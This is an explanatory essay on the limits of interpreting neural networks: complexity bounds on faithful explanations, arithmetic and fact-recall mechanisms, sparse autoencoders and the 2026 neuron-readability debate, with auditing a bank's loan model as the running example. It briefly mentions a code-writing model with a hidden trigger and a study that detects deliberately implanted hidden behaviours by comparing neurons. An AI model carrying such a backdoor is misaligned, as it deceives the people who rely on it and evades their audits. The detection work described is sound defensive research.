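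The counting argument does not show that any particular network lacks a short description. Rao measures a function's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and no general procedure can calculate this length. So researchers can prove that most functions are incompressible without being able to tell whether a given model computes one of them.

### What the recent proofs assume

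Rao also proves that the output of any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from the model's output on at least one input. An explanation here is a program that produces an answer for every possible input. If it agreed with the model everywhere, it would be a complete description of the model, so the model would be equally simple. One wrong answer among 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts would satisfy the theorem, and it might be on a prompt that nobody will ever write.

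Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. Leaving out some small terms, their inequality is

length of explanation + surprise ≥ complexity of the right output

All three quantities are in bits. The explanation covers one input and must let a computer recover the model's output probabilities to any desired precision. Surprise is low when the model gives the right output a high probability. Complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. The inequality holds because someone could use the probabilities recovered from the explanation to encode the right output in about as many bits as the surprise. The explanation and the encoded output would together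 form a program that produces the right output, and that program cannot be shorter than the shortest one.

The theorem can require a long explanation when the right output is long and depends on the input in a complicated way. It sets almost no minimum length for explaining a loan refusal, because a program that prints "refuse" is tiny. The theorem also concerns reproducing an output rather than giving reasons for it. If a model refuses an applicant with a probability of exactly 97%, then "refuse, 97%; approve, 3%" counts as a completely faithful explanation, but an auditor learns nothing from it about why the model refused. Suzuki and Wang note that their reasoning extends to a model's internal activity if that activity is counted as part of the output. The minimum length could then be large, but only for an explanation that reproduces all of that activity.

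Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work. They conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This is a reasonable aim for an auditor, provided the omitted parts would not change the verdict.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) studies short explanations that approximate a model around one input. Such an explanation can be accurate on average over nearby inputs and still be wrong about the inputs that share the facts it cites. For example, a notice that cites a long loan and low savings might be a poor guide to decisions about applicants with both problems. The paper's guarantee against this weakens exponentially as the explanation cites more facts, because fewer inputs share all of them. The paper reports that, in practice, when a short explanation met its conditions, a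 small average error was a reliable sign that the explanation was also right about the inputs that share its facts.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) offers a more hopeful theorem, that a faithful and useful explanation exists whenever a nearly optimal model does. The proof assumes that an explanation that departs from the model must predict less well. This assumption is doubtful if being faithful means matching the model's internal steps, because, as D'Amour argues, models can be equally accurate and work quite differently.

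### Rare cases

A tight limit on length tends to exclude rare cases, because omitting them barely reduces average accuracy. In the earlier example of 10,000 loan decisions, the general rule took 200 bits and the list of its 500 exceptions took about 2,860. But the list was that long only because the exceptions had nothing in common. If 300 of them came from self-employed applicants whose income the model misreads, and an extra 100-bit clause identified exactly those 300, listing the other 200 would take about 1,400 bits. The whole explanation would shrink from about 3,060 bits to about 1,700 and still reproduce every decision.

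Hendrycks and Hiscott do not measure how often rare cases share a reason in this way. Some behaviours seem to consist of many unrelated special cases, so the frequency probably varies from task to task.

More accuracy does not always require a longer explanation. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) study how deep a decision tree must be to imitate a yes-or-no classifier using only certain simple questions. They prove that there are only three possibilities. In the first, trees cannot get arbitrarily close to the classifier. In the second, they can, but the required accuracy alone does not set a limit on the depth needed. In the third, a single fixed depth is enough for any accuracy and any mix of cases.

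A classifier that picks out the points inside a circle on a map can illustrate all of these. If a decision tree can test only how far north a point is, it cannot separate the inside from the outside. If it can test which side of any straight line a point is on, it can get as close as anyone likes, but it needs more lines as the points crowd around the circle's edge. If no points fall in a narrow ring just outside the edge, a polygon drawn within that ring separates the inside from the outside perfectly, with a fixed number of lines.

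The theorem covers explanations of a whole classifier, and an explanation of the fixed depth could still be far too deep for a person to read. It does suggest that a case needs more explanation when it is close to the line between approval and refusal. A rare application far from that line might need no extra explanation.

An explanation of a single decision does not have to leave out rare cases, since the decision under review may be one. The danger is in applying a general account of the model to an unusual applicant. Tools may also fail on unusual cases. Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher whom Ball quotes, has suggested that most of a network's features may be rare, and that features rarer than some level may be effectively impossible to find. Readers can also make mistakes. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the New York University professor Bob Rehder, who warns that explanations lead learners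 to search for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions.

The claim that risk often arises in rare cases is plausible, but plenty of harm occurs in common ones, such as the loan applications in which religion swayed Claude Sonnet 4. A rare danger can also have a simple cause, like the code-writing model's hidden 2024 trigger. The argument succeeds only if the dangerous cases are also the ones that lack short explanations, and rarity alone does not show that. When a dangerous decision does lack a short explanation, auditors who skip the decisions they cannot explain will miss it.

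### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

A short explanation can still be impossible to understand if it relies on concepts that people do not have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that people could learn some of a model's unfamiliar concepts with effort or a good translation. They call the rest alien concepts, which affect what the model does but could never be understood by any human. A longer explanation would not help with these.

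In its strong form, the opposing conjecture, called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of "explanatory complexity"; in its weak form, it is that they can understand most of it. The idea resembles one from the physicist David Deutsch, who compares explanation to computation. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps any mind that can explain things in general can understand any other mind of its class.

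Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true. They also leave to later work how to define the classes and how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour. One measure they mention, the share of variance explained, is a kind of average, so it could be high even if the explanation failed on a few important decisions.

Even if the strong form is true, a bank may be unable to audit its loan decisions. The strong form assumes that people have as much time as they need, along with memory aids, other tools and good, concise explanations. It could be true even if understanding one refusal took a year, which would be too long for an audit in practice.

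If the strong form is false but the weak form is true, people could understand most of a model's important behaviour but would never understand the rest. An auditor would need a way to tell which decisions depended on the part no one understood. If the weak form is false too, Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect research on model internals to meet obstacles it cannot overcome, and they advise researchers who study internals for safety to consider other work. People could then end up living in a world built on knowledge that no human understands.

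Some checks would still work even then, because an auditor can change an input and see how the model's outputs change without understanding any of the model's concepts.

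## Behaviours made of many special cases

A short explanation can cover a model's rare cases if they share a few reasons. Two kinds of mechanism make that difficult. A high-cardinality mechanism consists of very many separate items, such as a table of facts. In a long-tailed mechanism, a few common cases account for much of the behaviour and very many rare cases account for the rest.

A table of national and regional capitals may have thousands of entries, but they all have the same form, so someone who has seen one knows how to use the others. English plurals are long-tailed. Adding "-s" works for most nouns, a few more rules cover words like "boxes" and "cities", and "children", "geese" and "sheep" are exceptions. Such a set of overlapping rules can be much smaller than the table, but it is irregular, so someone who has learned the first ten rules can't predict the eleventh.

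When an auditor asks about one decision, a single entry explains an answer that came from the table. If the answer came from overlapping rules, the explanation may need a dozen rules and an account of how the model weighs them when they conflict.

### One algorithm for every sum

The small transformer that learned modular addition, which Sharkey and colleagues cite, had neither problem. Neel Nanda and colleagues described its method in 2023, and researchers now call it the Clock algorithm. To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, turn the hand by 9 × 30 = 270 degrees and then by another 150. The total of 420 degrees is one full turn plus 60, so the answer is 2. A network can combine the two turns using the cosine and sine of each angle:

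cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

The network runs several such clocks at different speeds and picks the answer that fits them all. This description stays the same length however many hours the clock has. A table of every sum would grow from 144 entries for a 12-hour clock to 144 million for a 12,000-hour clock.

Other networks trained on the same task seemed to use a different method, called Pizza. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, both methods carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In one Pizza network, which adds on a 59-hour clock, neurons in one cluster that respond strongly to a number also respond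 to the numbers four above and four below it. Each cluster narrows down the answer, and together the clusters identify it.

### Arithmetic from rules of thumb

General-purpose language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how these models do it, and what they found looked far less orderly. They gave addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =", to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, all open models released between 2021 and 2024.

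To find the parts that matter, the researchers replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem and checked how much the answer's probability changed. In the smaller Llama 3 model, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and the perceptrons in the second half of the model produce the answer, using only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%.

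Most of these neurons seemed to follow a rule of thumb. One responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result has a certain pattern of digits or leaves a certain remainder when divided. Many such rules apply to 226 − 68. Each raises the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

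Researchers examined the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation and matched 91% of them to at least one type of rule. A complete list for addition would therefore have about 2,900 entries. Reading it at ten seconds per entry would take about eight hours, and the reader would still have to work out how the rules combine.

No single rule explains an answer. When the researchers switched off all the model's neurons that followed one rule, its accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The model still got most of them right because other rules supported the same answers.

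Errors were even harder to explain. The researchers compared 50 wrong answers with 50 right ones to test their suspicion that the model failed when too few rules covered a problem. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. An auditor who asked why the model got a particular sum wrong would learn only that many neurons had each supported the correct answer a little too weakly.

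Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, by looking at patterns of activity, so the model's actual divisions may be different. They also warn that arithmetic may work differently in models that split numbers into single digits.

### What newer studies found

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gave a much shorter account of similar models. It found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent each number on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle of period 10 tracks the last digit, and the one of period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even. To add two numbers, the models combine their helices into a helix for the sum, as in the Clock algorithm.

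The two accounts may describe the same neurons, since a neuron that responds to even results could be reading the circle of period 2. If so, one formula could replace thousands of separate rules. But Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, and they fitted it to 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, for a total of almost 124,000. The fitted neurons gave about 75% of the performance of the real ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not determine exactly how the model combines the two helices.

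In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, uses a mixture of methods to add numbers. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, another works out its last digit, and the model combines the two. A review of the paper describes a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, responding to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promoting answers ending in 5.

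Sometimes one mechanism serves many tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. A group of 28 neurons in one layer does the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output the total from the month question. When they did this with month questions the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, that total was right 63% of the time. In those cases, an auditor could say that the model had added correctly but failed at the conversion, which is far more useful than a list of weak neurons.

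Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models largely use the same rule-of-thumb neurons for symbols, computer code and word problems. Llama 3 8B sometimes solved an addition or subtraction problem as code or as a word problem but failed on the same problem in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected over 97% of these failures. The researchers sorted the rules into eleven families. For addition in symbols, the three largest families, which cover digit patterns, remainders and ranges of the result, account for 78% of the labels, so a reader could learn the main kinds of rule in minutes. Learning what each neuron does would take much longer, particularly as only 31% of the shared neurons, on average, received exactly the same labels in all three formats.

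The account based on circles doesn't fit every newer model well. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. They found 22 directions in the model's activity, out of 3,840, that they could use to replace one answer with another. This worked in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and on whether the problem was text or an image. The 11 directions that best matched the circles had only 23% of the effect of the full set, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's representation of a number is therefore still compact, but researchers can't assume that an explanation of one model's arithmetic holds for another's.

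Some behaviours rely on only a few rules of thumb. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models' preferences depended mainly on two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. Errors were concentrated among near-ties, where the cues often conflict. This explanation fits in a sentence, and an auditor can use it to predict where mistakes are likely.

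Arithmetic may have more in common with remembering facts than with other kinds of reasoning. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes a way to remove the parts of a model's weights that mainly support reciting memorised text. Removing them disproportionately hurt arithmetic and the recall of facts, but mostly spared logical reasoning without numbers and the ability to answer questions whose answers were in the prompt.

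### Looking up facts

In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, retrieves the sport an athlete plays. They tested it on 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, with prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They found the general outline of the process. Early attention layers combine the first name and surname, and perceptron layers 2 to 6 turn the pair into a representation of the athlete. Later attention heads extract the sport from that representation, and a simple probe can do the same.

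The researchers could not work out what happens inside those five perceptron layers. They tested whether the first few layers give each name an arbitrary code, which the rest look up. If so, a probe for the sport should do no better than chance on the coded names, but its accuracy improved steadily through those layers. They also ruled out a simpler scheme, in which neurons detect a full name in a single step. They gave up after six or seven months of full-time work, but did not claim to have shown that a readable account was impossible.

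The team came to suspect that there was little structure to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone guess that George Brett played baseball, so a network has to store each fact separately. A name's cultural origin is a weak hint at best. A network could store the facts readably, with one neuron for each person, but this would be wasteful, and training doesn't favour it over a compact arrangement that is hard to read. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of numbers, and these were no easier to read.

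The evidence is limited. The five layers have about 10,000 neurons each, so many different accounts of what the neurons do could fit 1,500 facts. The study also predates the 2026 findings on neurons that store facts.

Recalling a stored fact can also be complicated. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". It found several independent mechanisms that each add support for some answers, and the model gives the correct answer because their support for it adds up. An auditor who found only one of these mechanisms could easily mistake it for the whole explanation.

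Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that it was still unclear how models store facts. They built perceptron layers that hold a chosen set of facts. Researchers know exactly what such a layer contains, so they could use one to test their tools for reading facts out of ordinary models.

### How rare concepts escape the dictionary

Rare concepts are also difficult to find with sparse autoencoders. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name every London borough, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them.

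The researchers then looked for features that matched the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 names from each category. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often its name appeared in text. For a dictionary with N active features, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature if its frequency was slightly below

1 / N

The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but only about 12 million of them were active anywhere in a sample of 10 million tokens. Some of the others may have stood for concepts too rare to appear in the sample. With about 12 million active features, the dictionary would have separate features for roughly half of the concepts that occur once in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues expect that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require about a billion active features and a proportional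 increase in training data.

A larger dictionary would barely lengthen the explanation of a single decision. Going from 12 million features to a billion raises the number of bits needed to identify each active feature from about 23.5 to 30. Most of the added work would be in training the dictionary and labelling its features. Just reading a billion labels, at one per second without a break, would take almost 32 years.

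A concept without its own feature can still appear in an explanation as a combination of features. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. An auditor could easily miss the combination. Suppose a loan model has learned to recognise a small religious community from the farming cooperative its members use. The explanation of a refusal might list "farming cooperative" and "rural Ohio", and an auditor who had never heard of the community would not connect either one with religion.

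### When a table counts as an explanation

The sentence "The model looks up the athlete and returns the sport" describes the form of a table, however many entries the table has. Under ARC's surprise accounting, a stored table counts as a good enough explanation when nothing shorter exists. Whether the one-sentence description is enough for an audit depends on what the auditor is questioning.

Suppose a bank's model stores a score for each of a million postcodes and adds the relevant one to every application. This description is enough for an auditor to question the mechanism, since postcodes can stand in for race. If an applicant thinks the score for her own postcode is wrong, the auditor can check that score against local repayment records without reading the others.

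A regulator who wants to know whether any postcode has an unjustified score needs the whole table. But this is an audit of the model's general behaviour, and a computer program could check the entries because they all have the same form.

An auditor has to find an entry before questioning it. The Google DeepMind team did not work out how Pythia stores an athlete's sport, but a probe could read which sport the model had retrieved. Reading the retrieved value would be enough for many audits, provided that changing it also changed the decision.

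Rules of thumb are harder to explain than a table. A description of their general form can be just as short, such as "the model adds up small contributions from many neurons", and might satisfy an auditor who asks about the form. But no single entry produces the answer to 226 − 68, so to explain it an auditor would have to list the rules that applied and say how strongly each one counted. A decision that rests on a few hundred overlapping rules can therefore need a longer explanation than one that comes from a table with a million entries.

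### How the choice of inputs affects the result

How readable a model seems also depends on which inputs researchers study. The LessWrong contributor testingthewaters made this argument in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (November 2026), a response to Goodfire, a company that studies model internals. Goodfire had reported that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, and testingthewaters asked which texts that conclusion was based on. One purpose of studying a model's internals is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and success on ordinary text is weak evidence that researchers can do this. A simple test of an explanation is whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

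The post suggests several harder kinds of text, including invented patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, odd strings that make models malfunction, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and prompts designed to get round its safeguards. It reports no experiments on them, so it gives a reason to doubt Goodfire's conclusion but no evidence that the conclusion is wrong.

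The arithmetic studies give the argument some support. Nikankin et al., Naganna et al. and Juan et al. all identified their mechanisms using problems that the models answered correctly. This makes the mechanisms easier to find, but an auditor is often more interested in the models' failures.

The comparisons of lengths show how much the choice of inputs can matter. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly the model Qwen3-4B-Base would prefer one length to another. The true difference between the lengths explained 69% of the variation over all pairs, but only 2% among near-ties, where the longer length was at most about 1.6 times the shorter. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the true difference hardly varies among near-ties. But the two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82% of the variation over all pairs and 76% among near-ties.

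A researcher who tested only easy pairs could have concluded that the model converts the units properly. A bank could make a similar mistake by checking its explanations on a random sample of loan applications, if few of them were close to the approval threshold.

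## How many neurons a decision uses, and whether they can be read

Nikankin and colleagues found an arithmetic circuit in which about 200 neurons per layer produced the answer, and most of those neurons followed a rule that can be stated in a few words. The length of any explanation built from neurons depends on how many neurons the decision uses and how many words it takes to describe each one. Researchers argued about both numbers in late 2026.

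The argument began in October with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire. It claims that people can understand most neurons in modern models directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history".

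Earlier attempts to read neurons had gone badly. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic's researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

### The two poles of a neuron

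Each neuron in a perceptron layer reads the current list of numbers, x, and calculates one number from it, its activation. It then adds a fixed list, w, multiplied by that activation. In SwiGLU, a design that many current language models use, the calculation is

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

contribution = activation × w

Training determines g, u and w. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works like a gate. When the gate is open, the neuron adds w if the second factor is positive and subtracts it if the second factor is negative.

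Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. Each pole can have its own function, so Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons. A neuron uses at most one pole on any given token, so an auditor explaining a single output needs only that pole's description.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known evidence against reading a network one neuron at a time came from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responded strongly to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as a sign of superposition, in which a network with too few neurons combines things in one neuron only because they rarely occur together. If they are right, knowing that a neuron responds to cats doesn't help anyone work out what else it responds to.

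The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), in *推翻一切！* (2026), describes how Cammarata's team re-examined the neuron. Researchers had studied such neurons by having a program generate the image that activated them most. InceptionV1's training set contained many cats and dogs, so these images tended to include whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron responded to them. The team made the program generate images that activated the neuron more as real images do, and looked for the images that suppressed it most. They found that the neuron responded to V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls and wheels, suppressed it.

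Cammarata also withdrew an example he and Chris Olah found in 2019, which seemed to show a network storing a car feature across a group of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, and pass this on to both the car and dog circuits.

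"V shape" is a much shorter and more accurate description than a list of cats, cars, foxes and flames, but it is less useful to an auditor. Knowing that a V-shape neuron was active tells an auditor little about whether a self-driving car recognised a pedestrian. The auditor would need to know how later neurons used that neuron's output.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata thinks most of the neurons that still seem to do several unrelated things are examples of recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from its original job to related ones during training. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the combination was arbitrary.

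To test this against superposition, Cammarata's team cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch, Leiphone reports. Superposition predicts that each of the ten would respond to unrelated features. Instead, each responded to a broader category. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten that had each detected curves at a particular angle. Cammarata reports the same pattern in versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of 300. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

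This is good evidence about one image model, but the ten neurons came from a layer that detects simple shapes. Those shapes fit into obvious broader categories, unlike unrelated facts such as which sport each athlete plays.

Recursive generalization can also make a neuron's description long. In Leiphone's example, a neuron for canola flowers extends to other yellow things, then to round things, then to dogs in flower fields and finally to broccoli. Each step makes sense in hindsight, but a reader who knew only about the canola flowers would not predict the broccoli, so the description has to list it.

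### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and his team does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The estimate depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so its number of jobs depends on how weak a response the researcher counts. Tools can also miscount. An automated check listed several unrelated jobs for this neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata included the figure partly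 because early reviewers wanted a number, and warns against treating it as precise.

A percentage of poles also says nothing about how many of them a decision uses. Suppose researchers understand 97% of poles and the gaps are scattered at random. A decision that uses 100 neurons then has about a 95% chance of including at least one that nobody understands:

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The gap may not matter if that neuron has little influence, but an auditor would have to measure its influence before ignoring it.

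### The first objections

Several researchers objected within days, and *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, summarizes three of their responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC, the group behind surprise accounting, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall situation.

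Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts poles with a recognizable function. ARC's standard for full understanding is much stricter, and as of January 2026 ARC had not met it even for a network with 432 parameters.

Nanda's team had already moved away from the goal that the essay revived. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained that they had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and to judge their progress by experiment. More readable neurons matter to a team with that aim only if they help solve those problems.

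Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far. According to *Media Monitor*, he said that the news was not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. He also promised technical results on modern language models. Potts had complained that the essay was a hunch. This was fair in October, when little more than preliminary audits supported the essay's claims about language models, but Goodfire published a technical paper on 10 November.

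### What happens when the weak activations go

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each perceptron layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

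That leaves 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer. In a model with 40 such layers, that would still be 12,800 neurons for every token. The researchers also left untouched one expert that processes every token.

A small rise in loss means that the model predicts ordinary text nearly as well as before. It doesn't guarantee that any particular decision stays the same. Suppose a model's average loss is 2, measured with natural logarithms, so that a text of 1,000 tokens has a total loss of 2,000. One of the tokens is the decision on a loan, and the correct word is "approve". If removing the weak activations lowers the probability of "approve" from 95% to 5%, the total rises by

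ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9

This is an increase of about 0.15%. A rise of 2.9% could come from 19 such reversals in every thousand tokens. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Tigges and colleagues report only modest effects on the model's capabilities. But before disregarding the weak activations behind a refusal, an auditor would have to switch them off for that application and check that the refusal stood.

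### Describing what each neuron does

Tigges and colleagues next asked how many roles each neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output, then grouped the results into distinct roles, or modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. Some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes. If that neuron appeared in the explanation of a refused insurance claim, an auditor who trusted its main label might wrongly conclude that the decision depended on the state rather than on a tornado.

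AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, another model used each description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text is an easy test of a neuron's description. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, the description "place names" would separate them from most random passages, but not from passages about Utah. A judge with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both for passages where it fires and for those where it doesn't. The judge will pick out 95 of the 100, along with 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one in six of its picks will be correct.

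In a harder test, a model used a neuron's description to predict its activation on each token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which worsened the predictions of the model it belonged to, then substituted the simulated activations. Where the neuron fired strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For instance, if switching a neuron off raised the loss by 10 units and at most 8 were recoverable, the simulated activations would recover just under 6. This is a better test of an explanation than detection because it measures whether the description preserves the neuron's effect on the model.

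However, the simulation score applies to one neuron at a time, and a decision may use thousands. Errors in the descriptions could cancel out if they were unrelated, or add up if the descriptions all missed the same kind of detail, and the score for a single neuron doesn't show which would happen.

The researchers also had a model write new text from the descriptions, and that text made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions must therefore capture something that drives the neurons. But the text that makes a neuron fire most strongly need not resemble the inputs on which it contributes to an ordinary decision.

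All of these results are best for strong activations. Neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is in roughly the top or bottom 3% of its range, and the descriptions also predict those activations most precisely. This helps auditors, because the activations they can read best are usually the ones that matter most. But auditors who rely on this too much could miss errors like Llama 3's arithmetic mistakes, which came from many neurons that each supported the correct answer a little too weakly.

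Plausible descriptions can also arise where there is nothing to describe. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several methods for studying AI models, including sparse autoencoders, can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. A score for a neuron's description means more if the same procedure scores much lower on a random network or a random direction in the model's activity. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons do.

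The work also does not show whether neurons are as readable in the models most people use. Testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

### Reading what a neuron adds

Most attempts to describe neurons begin with the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026), instead looks at what each neuron contributes to a model's output.

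One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds support for the word "John" both when a prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not explain why it responds to these two seemingly unrelated topics. The neuron's activation is negative in both cases, so it supports "John" by subtracting its fixed list of word scores.

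An audit of one decision depends less on how many concepts a neuron contributes overall than on whether it contributes more than one at a time. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A reader who has learned what an output means in one layer can therefore usually recognize it in another.

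Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which agrees with earlier evidence that models spread facts across many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but readable, and that models recall them through several interpretable paths.

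This is more encouraging than the Google DeepMind team's failure to read the layers that look up an athlete's sport. It also means a stored fact may not provide the one-line explanation that a table entry would. If a model refused a loan because it recalled that the applicant's employer had gone bankrupt, the recall might involve separate neurons for the company, its industry, insolvency and the news coverage. Each neuron would be easy to understand, but switching off any one might change nothing. An auditor who tested them individually could therefore wrongly conclude that the bankruptcy had no effect.

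Readable neurons can be useful even to someone who doesn't read all of them. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), used individual neurons to detect harmful text. They generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The study also examined models that others had deliberately given hidden behaviours through extra training. Comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The auditor can focus on the neurons that changed, but needs a copy of the model from before the extra training.

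### Larger models use more neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reported a similar measurement for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep on every token for loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no router and use every part of the network on each token.

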